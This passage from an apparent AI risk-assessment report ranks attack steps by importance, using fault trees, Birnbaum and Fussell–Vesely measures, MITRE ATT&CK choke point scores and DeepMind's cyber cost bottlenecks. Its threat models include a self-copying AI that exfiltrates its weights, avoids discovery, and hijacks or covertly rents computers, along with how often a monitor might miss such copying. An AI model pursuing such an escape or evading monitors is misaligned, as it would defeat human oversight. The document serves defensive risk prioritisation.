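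Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. In *CogBattery*, too, it correlated at about 0.8 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. If bigger models do better at everything, scores will rise together even if the skills are separate. The general factor would then help testers compare a small model with a large one, but would be less useful for comparing two large models released in the same month. In *DEPART* (2026), which compared models on reasoning benchmarks, a model's overall level typically differed from the average by about 6 percentage points, while its strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks shifted its scores by about 12.

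Expert intuition about which tasks require the same capability may not help much either. Scores on tasks that psychologists group under working memory correlated at 0.32 in people but 0.08 in the models that *CogBattery* covers. For another pair of tasks, the correlation was 0.06 in people and 0.44 in models. An expert who judges that two steps of an attack require the same skill is probably thinking of human attackers, and could be wrong about an AI model acting alone.

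### One general measure or a test for each step

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability makes models better at apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

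If the deep explanation is right, testers could learn almost as much from a general measure as from a set of tests for chokepoint capabilities. Developers already rely on this idea to some extent, and may skip the more expensive tests when a new model scores consistently lower on general benchmarks than one they have already judged safe. The Frontier Model Forum warns that these inferences become less reliable near a threshold, and that a model can look similar overall while improving in a narrow area that matters for risk.

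If the contingent explanation is right, testers need a separate test for each step, and they save work only where two pathways require the same capability. Epoch AI found some evidence for this explanation in a second, smaller factor, which separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were relatively good at long tasks with software tools and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, apparently because Anthropic had concentrated on the software tasks. The factor was only borderline significant, and Epoch doesn't consider it strong evidence.

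A general score seems good enough to rule out a model that is clearly weaker than its predecessors, but not to decide which new steps a leading model can complete. Most of the evidence also comes from subjects like mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's general index contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a cybersecurity index, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*.

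Epoch has separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber security, but not for procurement. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does better at mathematics than its general score would predict. A similar gap on the cyber index would be a good reason to test that model's cyber skills more closely.

### Why dependence changes the numbers

Whether abilities are correlated also affects risk estimates. Suppose a pathway has three steps and one group in ten can complete each step. If the steps are independent, the chance that a group completes all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If a single skill determines success at all three, any group that completes the first step also completes the others, so the chance is 10%, a hundred times higher.

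Partial dependence gives a probability in between. If completing one step raised the chance of completing the next to 40%, the pathway would succeed 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6% of the time.

How much an AI model raises the pathway's chance of success also depends on whether the steps are independent. If they are, a model that makes one step certain raises the chance from 0.1% to 1%. If a single skill decides all three steps, a model that supplies this skill raises it from 10% to 100%.

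Different pathways can also be statistically dependent. Suppose that two pathways share a step with a 10% chance of success, and that each has its own final step with a 50% chance. Each pathway then succeeds 5% of the time. If the shared step either works for both or fails for both, the chance that both pathways succeed is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%. If the pathways were independent, it would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

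Sharing the step makes it ten times as likely that both catastrophes happen, but it lowers the chance of at least one from 9.75% to 7.5%, because the successes tend to occur together. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 either way. Sharing therefore matters most to someone who is especially worried about several disasters at once, or who wants one safeguard to stop both pathways. Neither reason applies if "procurement" is really a different skill in each pathway, since blocking one kind of purchase would leave the other open.

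Most current risk models assume independence, and modelling dependence properly takes a lot of work. One option is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. If a step depends on three earlier steps that can each succeed or fail, experts have to estimate eight probabilities, one for each combination. With ten earlier steps, they would have to estimate 1,024. They have little data to base these estimates on, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the extra quantities can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding them.

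An easier approach is to calculate the result twice, first assuming the steps are fully independent and then assuming they are fully dependent. If a developer would make the same decision at 0.1% and at 10%, it doesn't need to know more. Otherwise, it could test the same participants or models on two different steps and see whether the same ones succeed at both. This would also help show whether the steps meet the third criterion for sameness.

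The workshop participants also discussed whether different groups could build their risk models from shared components, such as a standard list of attackers' steps. This would avoid duplicate work and make the models easier to compare, but the groups would first have to agree on what each step includes. Otherwise, a group modeling a biological attack could use an estimate labeled "procurement" that was based on how easily an AI model can rent a server.

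## Fault trees and the ranking of steps by importance

Once testers know which steps in different pathways require the same capability, they still have to decide which step matters most. Engineers have a similar problem when they choose which pumps and valves to inspect first. Many use fault trees together with importance measures, which quantify how much the total risk depends on each part.

H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1962, under a US Air Force contract, to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Boeing soon applied them to the whole missile system and then to civil aircraft. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. According to Jackson and colleagues, this was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate how likely a complex system is to fail catastrophically.

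### Gates and cut sets

A fault tree has the unwanted event, called the top event, at the top and gates below it. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while the event above an OR gate happens if at least one of them does. Each branch ends in a basic event, which the analyst doesn't break down further.

A basic event in a reactor's fault tree is usually a failure, such as a pump that doesn't start, but in a fault tree for AI risk it is a harmful step that succeeds. OR gates therefore help attackers by giving them alternatives, and AND gates help defenders by requiring attackers to complete more steps.

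A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but not if any one of them is missing. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) uses the example of a reactor that gets its water through one valve from either of two pumps. The water stops if the valve sticks closed, which is one minimal cut set, or if both pumps fail, which is another. A stuck valve plus one failed pump isn't minimal, because the stuck valve is enough by itself.

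The self-copying AI from the earlier table of three pathways has two minimal cut sets, because it can either hijack computers or rent them:

- move weights, start copies, avoid discovery, break into computers;
- move weights, start copies, avoid discovery, raise money, buy covertly.

The infrastructure attack and the biological attack have one cut set each, which makes four in total. If the shared labels refer to the same capabilities, avoiding discovery appears in all four cut sets and covert buying in three. The two steps tied at three in the count of pathways, so counting cut sets better shows which steps an actor can go around. But it also inflates the score of any step in a pathway with many alternatives. Moving weights now scores two, the same as breaking into computers, even though it appears in only one pathway.

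Large trees can also have too many cut sets to list. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had more than 64 million cut sets. Engineers often keep only the smallest cut sets, which is reasonable when parts rarely fail. If each part fails one time in a thousand, a cut set with one part has a probability of one in a thousand, and a cut set with two parts, one in a million.

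Attack steps may succeed far more often than that, so the length of a pathway is less useful for estimating its probability. A pathway of five steps that each succeed half the time has a probability of about 3%, which is higher than the 1% for a pathway of two steps that each succeed one time in ten.

### Event trees

An event tree runs forward from an initial event to its possible outcomes. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, uses a parachute jump as an example in its 2013 glossary. If the main parachute opens, the jumper lands safely. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on the reserve. A fault tree attached to the branch where the reserve fails can cover causes such as a tangled parachute or a broken rip cord.

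An event tree for AI might start with a model copying its weights to an outside computer. If a monitor misses the copying one time in ten, and staff who get an alert fail to shut the copy down one time in five, the copy survives with probability 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.28. A fault tree could then break down why the monitor might miss the copying.

Fault trees are more useful than event trees for finding shared steps, because the same basic event can appear under several branches. Event trees are useful for showing the order of events and the points where someone could still intervene.

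### Four ways to rank a step

In the measures below, R is the total risk, which is the probability of the top event. With everything else unchanged, R(certain) is the total risk if one step always succeeds, and R(impossible) is the total risk if that step never succeeds.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Count | Number of minimal cut sets that contain the step |
| Birnbaum importance | R(certain) − R(impossible) |
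| Fussell–Vesely importance | Approximately [R − R(impossible)] / R |
| Risk achievement worth | R(certain) / R |

The count needs no probabilities. The other three need an estimate for every step.

Birnbaum defined his measure in 1969 (Borgonovo, 2022). It is the probability that a step is critical, meaning that, given how everything else has turned out, this step alone determines whether the top event happens.

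Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the risk that involves a step. Vesely and colleagues calculate it by adding up the probabilities of the cut sets that contain the step and dividing by the total. The NRC's glossary instead defines it as the share of the risk that disappears when the step's probability is set to zero. The two methods give nearly the same answer when cut sets rarely occur together.

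Vesely, Davis and colleagues introduced risk achievement worth in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (1983). They paired it with risk reduction worth, which is R / R(impossible) and ranks steps in the same order as Fussell–Vesely. They recommended reduction worth for choosing improvements and achievement worth for deciding which features engineers must keep reliable.

In an attack pathway, the difficulty of the step is the feature that has to stay reliable. A high achievement worth means that attackers usually fail at this step today and that the risk would rise sharply if they began to succeed.

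The three measures are closely related. If the steps are independent and a step succeeds with probability p, then:

R = p × R(certain) + (1 − p) × R(impossible)

It follows that:

- Fussell–Vesely = p × Birnbaum / R
- Risk achievement worth = 1 + (1 − p) × Birnbaum / R

A step's achievement worth can never be higher than 1/p, because R is at least p × R(certain). An easy step, with p close to 1, therefore has an achievement worth close to 1, even though its Fussell–Vesely importance can be high. A very hard step can have a high achievement worth but a low Fussell–Vesely importance.

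### A worked example

Suppose there are four pathways to catastrophe, each with two steps. Three start with a computer intrusion (I). The intruders then attack a power facility's control systems (A), copy an AI model's weights (C) or destroy a bank's records (D). In the fourth, someone makes a covert purchase (P) and builds a weapon (B). The minimal cut sets are {I, A}, {I, C}, {I, D} and {P, B}. We assume the steps are independent, and all the numbers in this example are invented.

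In the easy-intrusion version, intrusion succeeds 90% of the time, and A, C and D each succeed 1% of the time. The purchase succeeds 10% of the time, and building the weapon succeeds 50% of the time.

The chance that at least one of A, C and D succeeds is 1 − 0.99³ = 0.0297. Multiplying this by 0.9 for the intrusion gives 0.0267. The weapon pathway has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The total risk is R = 1 − (1 − 0.0267) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.0754, or about 7.5%.

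| Step | Probability | Count | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely | Achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.9 | 3 | 0.03 | 34% | 1.04 |
| A, C, D (each) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.84 | 11% | 12.0 |
| P | 0.1 | 1 | 0.49 | 65% | 6.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 65% | 1.6 |

Intrusion has the highest count and the lowest achievement worth. A model that made intrusion certain would raise the total risk only from 7.5% to 7.8%, because intruders already get in nine times out of ten. A model that made the attack on control systems certain would raise the risk to 90.5%. The purchase and the weapon each have a Fussell–Vesely importance of 65%, because blocking either one stops the most likely pathway.

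In the hard-intrusion version, intrusion succeeds 5% of the time, and A, C and D succeed half the time. Nothing else changes, and the total risk is about 9.2%.

| Step | Probability | Count | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely | Achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 3 | 0.83 | 45% | 9.6 |
| A, C, D (each) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 | 6% | 1.06 |
| P | 0.1 | 1 | 0.48 | 52% | 5.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 52% | 1.5 |

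Intrusion now ranks first by count, Birnbaum importance and achievement worth, but it still ranks below the purchase and the weapon by Fussell–Vesely importance. The cut sets are the same in both versions, so a tester could not have told from the count which situation they were in.

Analysts often estimate R by adding the probabilities of the cut sets, which Vesely and colleagues say is generally accurate to within 10% when R is below 0.1. The sum is close in the easy-intrusion version, at 7.7%. In the hard-intrusion version it is 12.5%, more than a third too high, because the three intrusion pathways tend to succeed together.

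The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI (2026), uses a slightly different approximation, the minimum cut set upper bound, which treats the cut sets as independent. It gives 11.9%, which isn't much better. Anyone who studies hard steps shared by many pathways should probably calculate R exactly.

### When counting is a good guide

Counting the cut sets that contain each step gives roughly the same ranking as Fussell–Vesely if all the cut sets are about equally likely. In that case, a step that appears in three cut sets out of four accounts for about three quarters of the risk. The cut sets are not equally likely in the easy-intrusion version, where each intrusion pathway has a probability of 0.9% and the weapon pathway has a probability of 5%. Intrusion would need to appear in six such pathways, instead of three, to rank above the purchase by Fussell–Vesely.

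A step's Birnbaum importance depends on how likely the rest of each pathway is to succeed. If the remaining steps are about equally easy in every pathway, a step that appears in more pathways will usually be critical more often. In the easy-intrusion version, the remaining steps are much harder in some pathways than in others. An intruder who gets in still has only a 1% chance of completing each of the next steps, while someone who completes a covert purchase has a 50% chance of building the weapon.

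A shared step must also be hard to have a high achievement worth. If a step succeeds 90% of the time, its achievement worth can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11, however many pathways contain it.

So if the shared step is hard now and the steps around it are fairly easy, counting pathways is a good guide to what a new AI capability would do. I think people usually have this case in mind when they call something a chokepoint, but it rests on an assumption about how likely each step is, which the count can't confirm.

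### Matching the measure to the question

Achievement worth and Birnbaum importance are the natural measures of the effect on total risk when a model gains a capability. Achievement worth assumes that the model makes a step certain, which is usually too strong an assumption. When the steps are independent, a smaller improvement raises the total risk by the step's Birnbaum importance times the change in its probability.

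In the easy-intrusion version, a model that raises the success rate of attacks on control systems from 1% to 10% adds 0.84 × 0.09 = 0.075 to the total risk, doubling it. Raising the probability of the purchase from 10% to 20% adds 0.049, and making intrusion certain adds only 0.003. For a developer deciding what to test for, the product of importance and plausible uplift seems more useful than any of the four measures alone.

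Fussell–Vesely is the better choice for estimating how much risk a safeguard removes by blocking a step. In the easy-intrusion version, blocking the purchase removes 65% of the risk and blocking intrusion removes 34%. A developer might reasonably test attacks on control systems first but spend its safeguards budget on blocking covert purchases.

Sometimes the goal is to choose the test that would be most informative. An important step may not need a test if everyone already knows how well the model does at it. The NRC's glossary includes a measure for this called uncertainty importance, which multiplies a step's Birnbaum importance by the standard deviation of its estimated probability. The standard deviation measures how far off the estimate is likely to be.

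Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 for both the purchase and intrusion, and 0.01 for attacks on control systems. In the easy-intrusion version, the uncertainty importance is about 0.024 for the purchase, 0.008 for attacks on control systems and 0.001 for intrusion. A tester should then probably start with the purchase, even though attacks on control systems have a higher achievement worth.

Each of these measures applies to one step at a time. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned the NRC's chairman in a letter, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), that a group of components can be important even when none of them is important individually. This limitation is serious for AI because a new model usually improves at many things at once.

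In the weapon pathway, for example, a model that doubles the success rate of either the purchase or the building alone adds 5 percentage points to the pathway's probability. A model that doubles both rates adds 15 points.

Groups of events also matter for safeguards. A minimal path set is a smallest group of events whose absence rules out the top event. In the worked example, blocking intrusion and either the purchase or the weapon stops all four pathways. A defender who didn't block intrusion would have to block four steps. This is a good argument for paying attention to shared steps. It doesn't depend on the probabilities, but it assumes that a defender can block a step completely.

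The committee reported that some nuclear operators had chosen Top Event Prevention Analysis, a method based on such combinations, over importance measures. It agreed that the method might have advantages for defence in depth.

The committee also called the choice of measure and the operators' cutoffs "somewhat arbitrary". In some applications, a component counted as highly significant if its Fussell–Vesely importance was above 0.1, if its achievement worth was above 100, or if the first was above 0.005 and the second above 2. By this rule, every step in the easy-intrusion version is highly significant, so developers couldn't use the reactor cutoffs unchanged. The committee wanted the experts who make the final decision to see the results of several methods and of sensitivity analyses, which show how the ranking changes when the assumptions change.

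### Adding severity

So far R has been the probability of at least one catastrophe, so a destroyed bank record and a regional power failure count equally. To include severity, an analyst can multiply each pathway's probability by the harm it would cause, add up the results, and use this expected harm in place of R.

If the attack on control systems does 100 units of harm and the other three outcomes do one unit each, expected harm in the easy-intrusion version is (0.009 × 100) + 0.009 + 0.009 + 0.05 = 0.968. The share that runs through the purchase falls from 65% to about 5%. Intrusion now has the largest share, at 95%, and attacks on control systems are second, at 93%.

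Intrusion's achievement worth changes less. Making intrusion certain would still raise expected harm by only about 11%, while making attacks on control systems certain would multiply it by 93. Intrusion is therefore now a very good step to safeguard, but a model that learned to carry it out would still add little to expected harm.

Severity can easily dominate the ranking, because harms can differ by factors of a thousand or more. Estimates of harm are also uncertain, so it's worth checking whether a step ranks high only because of one very large estimate.

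### Objections to fault trees

Attackers, unlike faulty equipment, look for another route when one is blocked. In the easy-intrusion tree, blocking intrusion lowers the total risk from 7.5% to 5%. But if the blocked attackers move their money and staff to the covert purchase, and its success rate rises from 10% to 15%, the risk returns to 7.5%. Fussell–Vesely importance therefore tends to overstate the value of a safeguard when attackers can switch routes.

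An analyst can partly correct for this by re-estimating the other steps after each safeguard, but that requires predicting how attackers will respond. The objection is weaker for a step that every pathway requires, since attackers have no other listed route to switch to. This gives some extra reason to put safeguards on shared steps.

Feedback is harder to represent because fault trees, as formally defined in *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023), contain no loops. A loop occurs when a model earns money, rents more computers and uses them to earn more money, or when a state steals one model's weights and uses that model to steal the next. An analyst can draw each round as a separate set of events, but the tree grows quickly. The NRC's glossary describes a possible alternative, dynamic risk assessment, in which a computer model tracks how the situation changes over time.

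Analysts who use fault trees also assume that they can name the ways things go wrong. Jackson and colleagues doubt that this holds for language models, which work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide their errors. Missing pathways, discussed earlier, affect some importance measures more than others.

If nobody had thought of the weapon pathway, intrusion's Fussell–Vesely importance in the easy-intrusion version would rise from 34% to 100%, and the achievement worth of attacks on control systems would rise from 12 to about 34. The Birnbaum importance of those attacks would rise only from 0.84 to 0.88. Fussell–Vesely importance and achievement worth are more sensitive to missing pathways because they divide by the total risk, which such omissions distort most.

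### Invented probabilities

Probably the most common complaint about quantitative models of AI risk is that people make up the numbers. Reactor engineers have records of component failures. Vesely and colleagues, for example, take from the Reactor Safety Study an estimate that a pump fails to start about once in a thousand attempts. But nobody has comparable records of AI models making covert purchases.

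NASA's experience is a warning against both trusting such numbers and giving up on them. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of success. This discouraged the agency from further quantitative risk analysis, and it relied on qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986, when it returned to fault trees and probabilities.

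Rankings need less precision than estimates of the total risk. Vesely and colleagues accept failure rates that are known only to within a factor of ten. They also suggest trying a high and a low value for each uncertain event. If the total risk barely changes, the event needs no more attention. If it changes a lot, the analyst should look for better data or break the event into smaller parts.

An analyst can also work out where a ranking changes. Nicoletti and colleagues developed algorithms that find the range of probabilities for which a statement about a fault tree is true. In the worked example, if intrusion succeeds 5% of the time and the probabilities for the purchase and weapon stay the same, intrusion has the highest achievement worth whenever A, C and D each succeed more than about 20% of the time. An expert who can't say whether those three rates are closer to 40% or 60% can still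 be fairly confident that intrusion ranks first.

Some checks need no probabilities. A rule that no single failure may disable a reactor means that the fault tree must have no cut set with only one event. A developer could adopt a similar rule that at least two obstacles must remain on every pathway. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine firm requirements of this kind with probability estimates. They argue that AI should do the same, but that today's models are too opaque to support strong guarantees.

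### Bayesian networks and STPA

Bayesian networks, which can model dependence between steps, are the closest alternative to fault trees. They can represent a cyber attack in which later stages are possible only after earlier ones succeed, or a single skill that helps with several steps. An analyst could also add the attackers' choice of route as an event, so that blocking intrusion automatically raises the probability that they choose the purchase route.

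Another advantage, according to Jackson and colleagues, is that analysts can enter a new benchmark result, red-team exercise or real incident into the network and get a revised probability for every connected event. They can also still calculate the four measures, except the count, by treating one step as certain or impossible and recalculating the total risk, as in a fault tree.

Large Bayesian networks are slow to compute, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated estimates for the many conditional probabilities these networks require. A Bayesian network therefore does little to solve the problem of invented probabilities, and can make it worse by requiring more of them. Standard networks don't allow loops either, so feedback still has to be spread over several rounds.

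STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, departs further from fault trees. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it for accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and diagram the controls meant to prevent them, including the feedback each controller receives. For each control action, they ask what would happen if someone left it out, took it when they shouldn't, took it at the wrong time, or stopped too soon.

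For a self-copying AI, one control action might be to pause an agent that appears to be moving weights. Even if the monitor works as designed, the pause could come too late because the monitor reads the logs only once an hour. An analyst who lists only the AI's steps could easily miss this. STPA also handles feedback naturally because it describes control loops.

Touzet and colleagues include STPA among the methods that developers could adapt for advanced AI. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so it can't show whether intrusion or covert purchasing should be tested first. It seems most useful before the ranking, for finding pathways and weak safeguards that a fault tree should then include.

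## Rankings of attack steps in cyber security

Cyber security has a long record of real attacks and a widely used catalogue of the steps in them, so analysts can rank steps using more data than would be available for most fault trees for AI risk. Three of their rankings use different measures: how many other steps connect to a step, how much the step costs an attacker, and how much an AI model would improve the attacker's chance of completing it.

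MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of attack steps that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, compiles from reports of real intrusions. Tactics are an attacker's goals, such as getting into a network (Initial Access) or running malicious code there (Execution). Techniques are ways to reach those goals, such as sending an email with a malicious attachment. One technique can serve several tactics. For example, Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* counts logging in with a stolen account towards four tactics.

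The October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques for business networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). There were 14 tactics until April, when MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Each of the two new tactics could therefore rank lower than Defense Evasion did.

### MITRE's choke point score

ATT&CK itself doesn't rank techniques. In 2022, a MITRE research group that works with companies published a way to do so. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top Attack Technique Methodology* combines three scores:

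- **Prevalence:** how often attackers have used the technique, with more weight on recent attacks.
- **Choke point:** how many other techniques lead into it or follow from it.
- **Actionability:** how many published ways there are to detect or block it.

If b techniques come before a given technique and a techniques come after it, its choke point score is:

C = w_b × u_b(b) + w_a × u_a(a)

The function u turns each count into a number from 0 to 1. It is 0 up to a lower cutoff, 1 above an upper cutoff, and rises linearly between them. The weights w_b and w_a add up to 1. Analysts set them by deciding how many techniques after a step are worth as much as one technique before it.

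With equal weights and invented cutoffs of 0 and 10, a technique with eight others before it and six after it scores (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. The upper cutoff limits how much a very long list on one side can add to the score, so a technique with 40 others before it and none after it scores only 0.5.

The Center's example of a likely choke point is process injection, which means running malicious code inside another program. Attackers can reach it in many ways and do many things afterwards. Defacing a website, by contrast, usually ends an attack, so it gets a low score.

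A technique with a high score isn't necessarily a chokepoint capability, because it can have many neighbours and still be easy to avoid. The score also covers only cyber attacks, so it can't show whether a step matters to a biological attack or a self-copying AI.

Steps at either end of an attack score low almost by definition. The analysts gave techniques under Reconnaissance and Resource Development a starting count of zero before and one after. Techniques under Impact, the tactic that covers the final damage, started with one before and zero after, and the analysts didn't consider what might follow them. All other techniques started with one before and one after.

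Resource Development includes buying servers and accounts, the cyber version of the covert buying in the earlier table of pathways. It gets a low choke point score because it comes early, even if attackers can't do without it. Using this score to choose AI tests would therefore bias the choice against procurement.

The prevalence score was based on much more data. Microsoft, which worked on the project, reports that the score used 1.1 million sightings of 184 techniques between April 2019 and July 2021. The sightings came from a Center for Threat-Informed Defense project whose contributors included Fortinet, Verizon and JP Morgan Chase. The analysts often couldn't tell whether a technique had become more common or companies had become better at detecting it.

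A few techniques were so common that nearly all the others would have scored close to zero. The analysts therefore capped the scale, for example by giving the top tenth of techniques the maximum score. With 184 techniques, this leaves about 18 tied for first place, so prevalence can't help choose among them for a top ten.

For the choke point score, analysts read public reports and judged by hand which techniques came before and after each technique. They call this method "highly subjective". The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top ATT&CK Techniques* adds that MITRE never intended ATT&CK for assigning values to techniques, and that the analysts' data was "hardly perfect".

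For a separate list of ransomware techniques, the Center added a score based on how many of 22 ransomware families (Microsoft calls them attacks) used each technique. Of these rankings, this one comes closest to counting pathways. But all 22 are versions of one threat model, and ransomware groups may copy each other's tools, so the count may partly reflect how widely one group's habits have spread.

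The choke point component may be changed or dropped. In February 2026, *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) announced a new version of the method and named prevalence and actionability as components, but not choke points. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top ATT&CK Techniques V1* page now directs users to a later version, and the Center still lists all three components for that version.

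Prevalence is also hard to measure, because public sources leave out many techniques. Cyentia's *Multi Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 public sources and found that a third of all techniques and 85% of sub-techniques appeared in none of them. Coverage was especially thin for steps before the intrusion, which isn't surprising, because a company can examine malicious code on its own computers but usually can't see an attacker renting a server.

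The ranking can also change quickly. Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) reports on a study of more than 1.1 million malicious files from 2025, which found that encryption of data for ransom had fallen by 38%. The 80% in the headline refers to eight of the ten most common techniques, not to ATT&CK as a whole.

### Attack graphs and minimal critical sets

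The Center's analysts wanted to replace their hand-made lists with attack graphs. An attack graph maps an attacker's possible routes, with arrows from each step to the steps it makes possible. A minimal critical set is a smallest group of steps that a defender has to remove to block every route to the attacker's goal. It is the counterpart of a minimal path set in a fault tree.

Suppose attackers want to shut down a turbine. They can enter the office network through phishing, a stolen password or a software flaw. Each way in lets them run commands with scripts or process injection. Either method then lets them steal files, encrypt disks, record keystrokes or cross into the control network. Only the crossing leads to the turbine, so there are six routes to it.

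The table uses equal weights and cutoffs of 0 and 5 for the choke point score.

| Step | Techniques before | Techniques after | Choke point score | Steps to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 3 | 4 | 0.7 | Scripts and process injection |
| Process injection | 3 | 4 | 0.7 | Scripts and process injection |
| Crossing into the control network | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | Crossing alone |

The crossing has less than half the score of the other two, but it is the only one that a defender could block on its own to protect the turbine. Blocking scripts achieves little if attackers can switch to process injection. The third minimal critical set consists of all three ways into the office network.

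If the defender also cares about stolen files, encrypted disks and recorded keystrokes, the smallest critical set becomes scripts and process injection, the two steps with the highest scores, because blocking the crossing doesn't prevent those harms. The choke point score is therefore a better guide to steps that lead to many kinds of harm than to steps that one particular catastrophe depends on.

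A critical set can be wrong if the graph leaves out a route. If an engineer's laptop connects directly to the control network, attackers may not need the crossing, and a defence that looked complete no longer works. Adding that route to the graph would hardly change the crossing's choke point score. Also, when attackers can use one technique at many points in a network, no known method always finds the smallest critical set quickly.

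More detailed records of attacks would help. The Center has developed Attack Flow, a format for recording the order of an attacker's steps. According to Sundar, the Center plans to add a machine learning model that suggests steps an incident report probably left out. But the model was trained on threat reports, so it may miss some of the early steps that those reports leave out.

### Google DeepMind's costly steps

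In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) looked for the steps that take attackers the most resources. They argue that AI will mainly change cyber attacks by greatly reducing the resources these steps take. For example, finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, which has limited attacks that use such flaws to well-funded groups.

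The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, analysed more than 12,000 instances in which people had tried to use AI in cyber attacks, together with Google's records of other incidents. They chose seven kinds of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing;
- malware;
- denial of service, which overloads a website or network;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications;
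- SQL injection, which sends commands to a website's database;
- zero-day attacks, which use unknown flaws;
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages.

The researchers then used incident data and expert judgement to find the bottlenecks. Ten security experts at Google reviewed thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. For each phase of an attack, they estimated how many days and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI tools. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000.

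They called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's resources. An attack can therefore have several bottlenecks, and a phase can be one even if attackers nearly always complete it.

| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (building the malicious file or tool) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (the final theft or damage) | 5 | 18% |
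| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Ranking phases by how often they are bottlenecks gives almost the same order as ranking them by average cost, except that exploitation and delivery tie. Counting the attacks that contain each phase would have been nearly useless, because the experts received a description of every phase of the attacks they assessed, so most phases would have scored about the same. A count is informative only after someone judges which phases are expensive.

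One attack can still distort the averages. Excluding SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign, lowers the average cost of the final phase from $525,000 to $16,500, though the phase's average share of the cost falls much less, from 17.6% to 11%. The expert panel was also small and from a single company, and only one expert made the initial estimates for six of the thirteen attacks.

Ranking attack steps by cost can give a very different order from ranking them by probability of success, because the costs of the steps add while their probabilities multiply. If AI made weaponization free, an average attack would cost 36% less, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If AI instead guaranteed success at a step that now succeeds one time in fifty, there would be fifty times as many successful attacks, provided the other steps stayed the same. A cost ranking can therefore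 understate the importance of a step that is cheap to attempt but usually fails.

### From costly steps to test results

Rodriguez and colleagues matched the bottlenecks to 50 hacking challenges that the company Pattern Labs had kept private, so that models couldn't have seen them in training. In each challenge, a model had to find a hidden piece of text and could run up to 30 commands. Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, solved 11: both of the simplest tasks, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones.

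The model did best at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, and worst at exploiting software flaws. The researchers concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that existing tests had covered evasion and persistence too little.

They want to combine such results into a "cost differential score" that shows how much a model could save attackers. A crude version multiplies the model's success rate by the share of an attack's cost that the skill accounts for. The table matches skills to phases only roughly, and it probably overstates the savings because it assumes that success on the challenges translates fully into savings in real attacks.

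| Skill tested | Success rate | Matching phases | Share of cost | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware development | 30% | Weaponization | 36% | 10.8% |
| Operational security | 40% | Installation, command and control | 10% | 3.8% |
| Reconnaissance | 11% | Reconnaissance | 19% | 2.1% |
| Exploitation | 6% | Exploitation | 10% | 0.6% |

Operational security had the highest success rate, but malware development offered nearly three times the saving because weaponization costs much more. Combining a step's success rate with its cost is the same idea as multiplying its importance by its plausible uplift.

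These success rates are now out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since reached Google's alert threshold for cyber capabilities, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. The largest change has arguably been in exploitation, the older model's weakest skill. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench isn't directly comparable, but a 100% success rate on the older model's challenges would raise the possible saving from exploitation in the table from 0.6% to about 10%, close to the figure for malware development.

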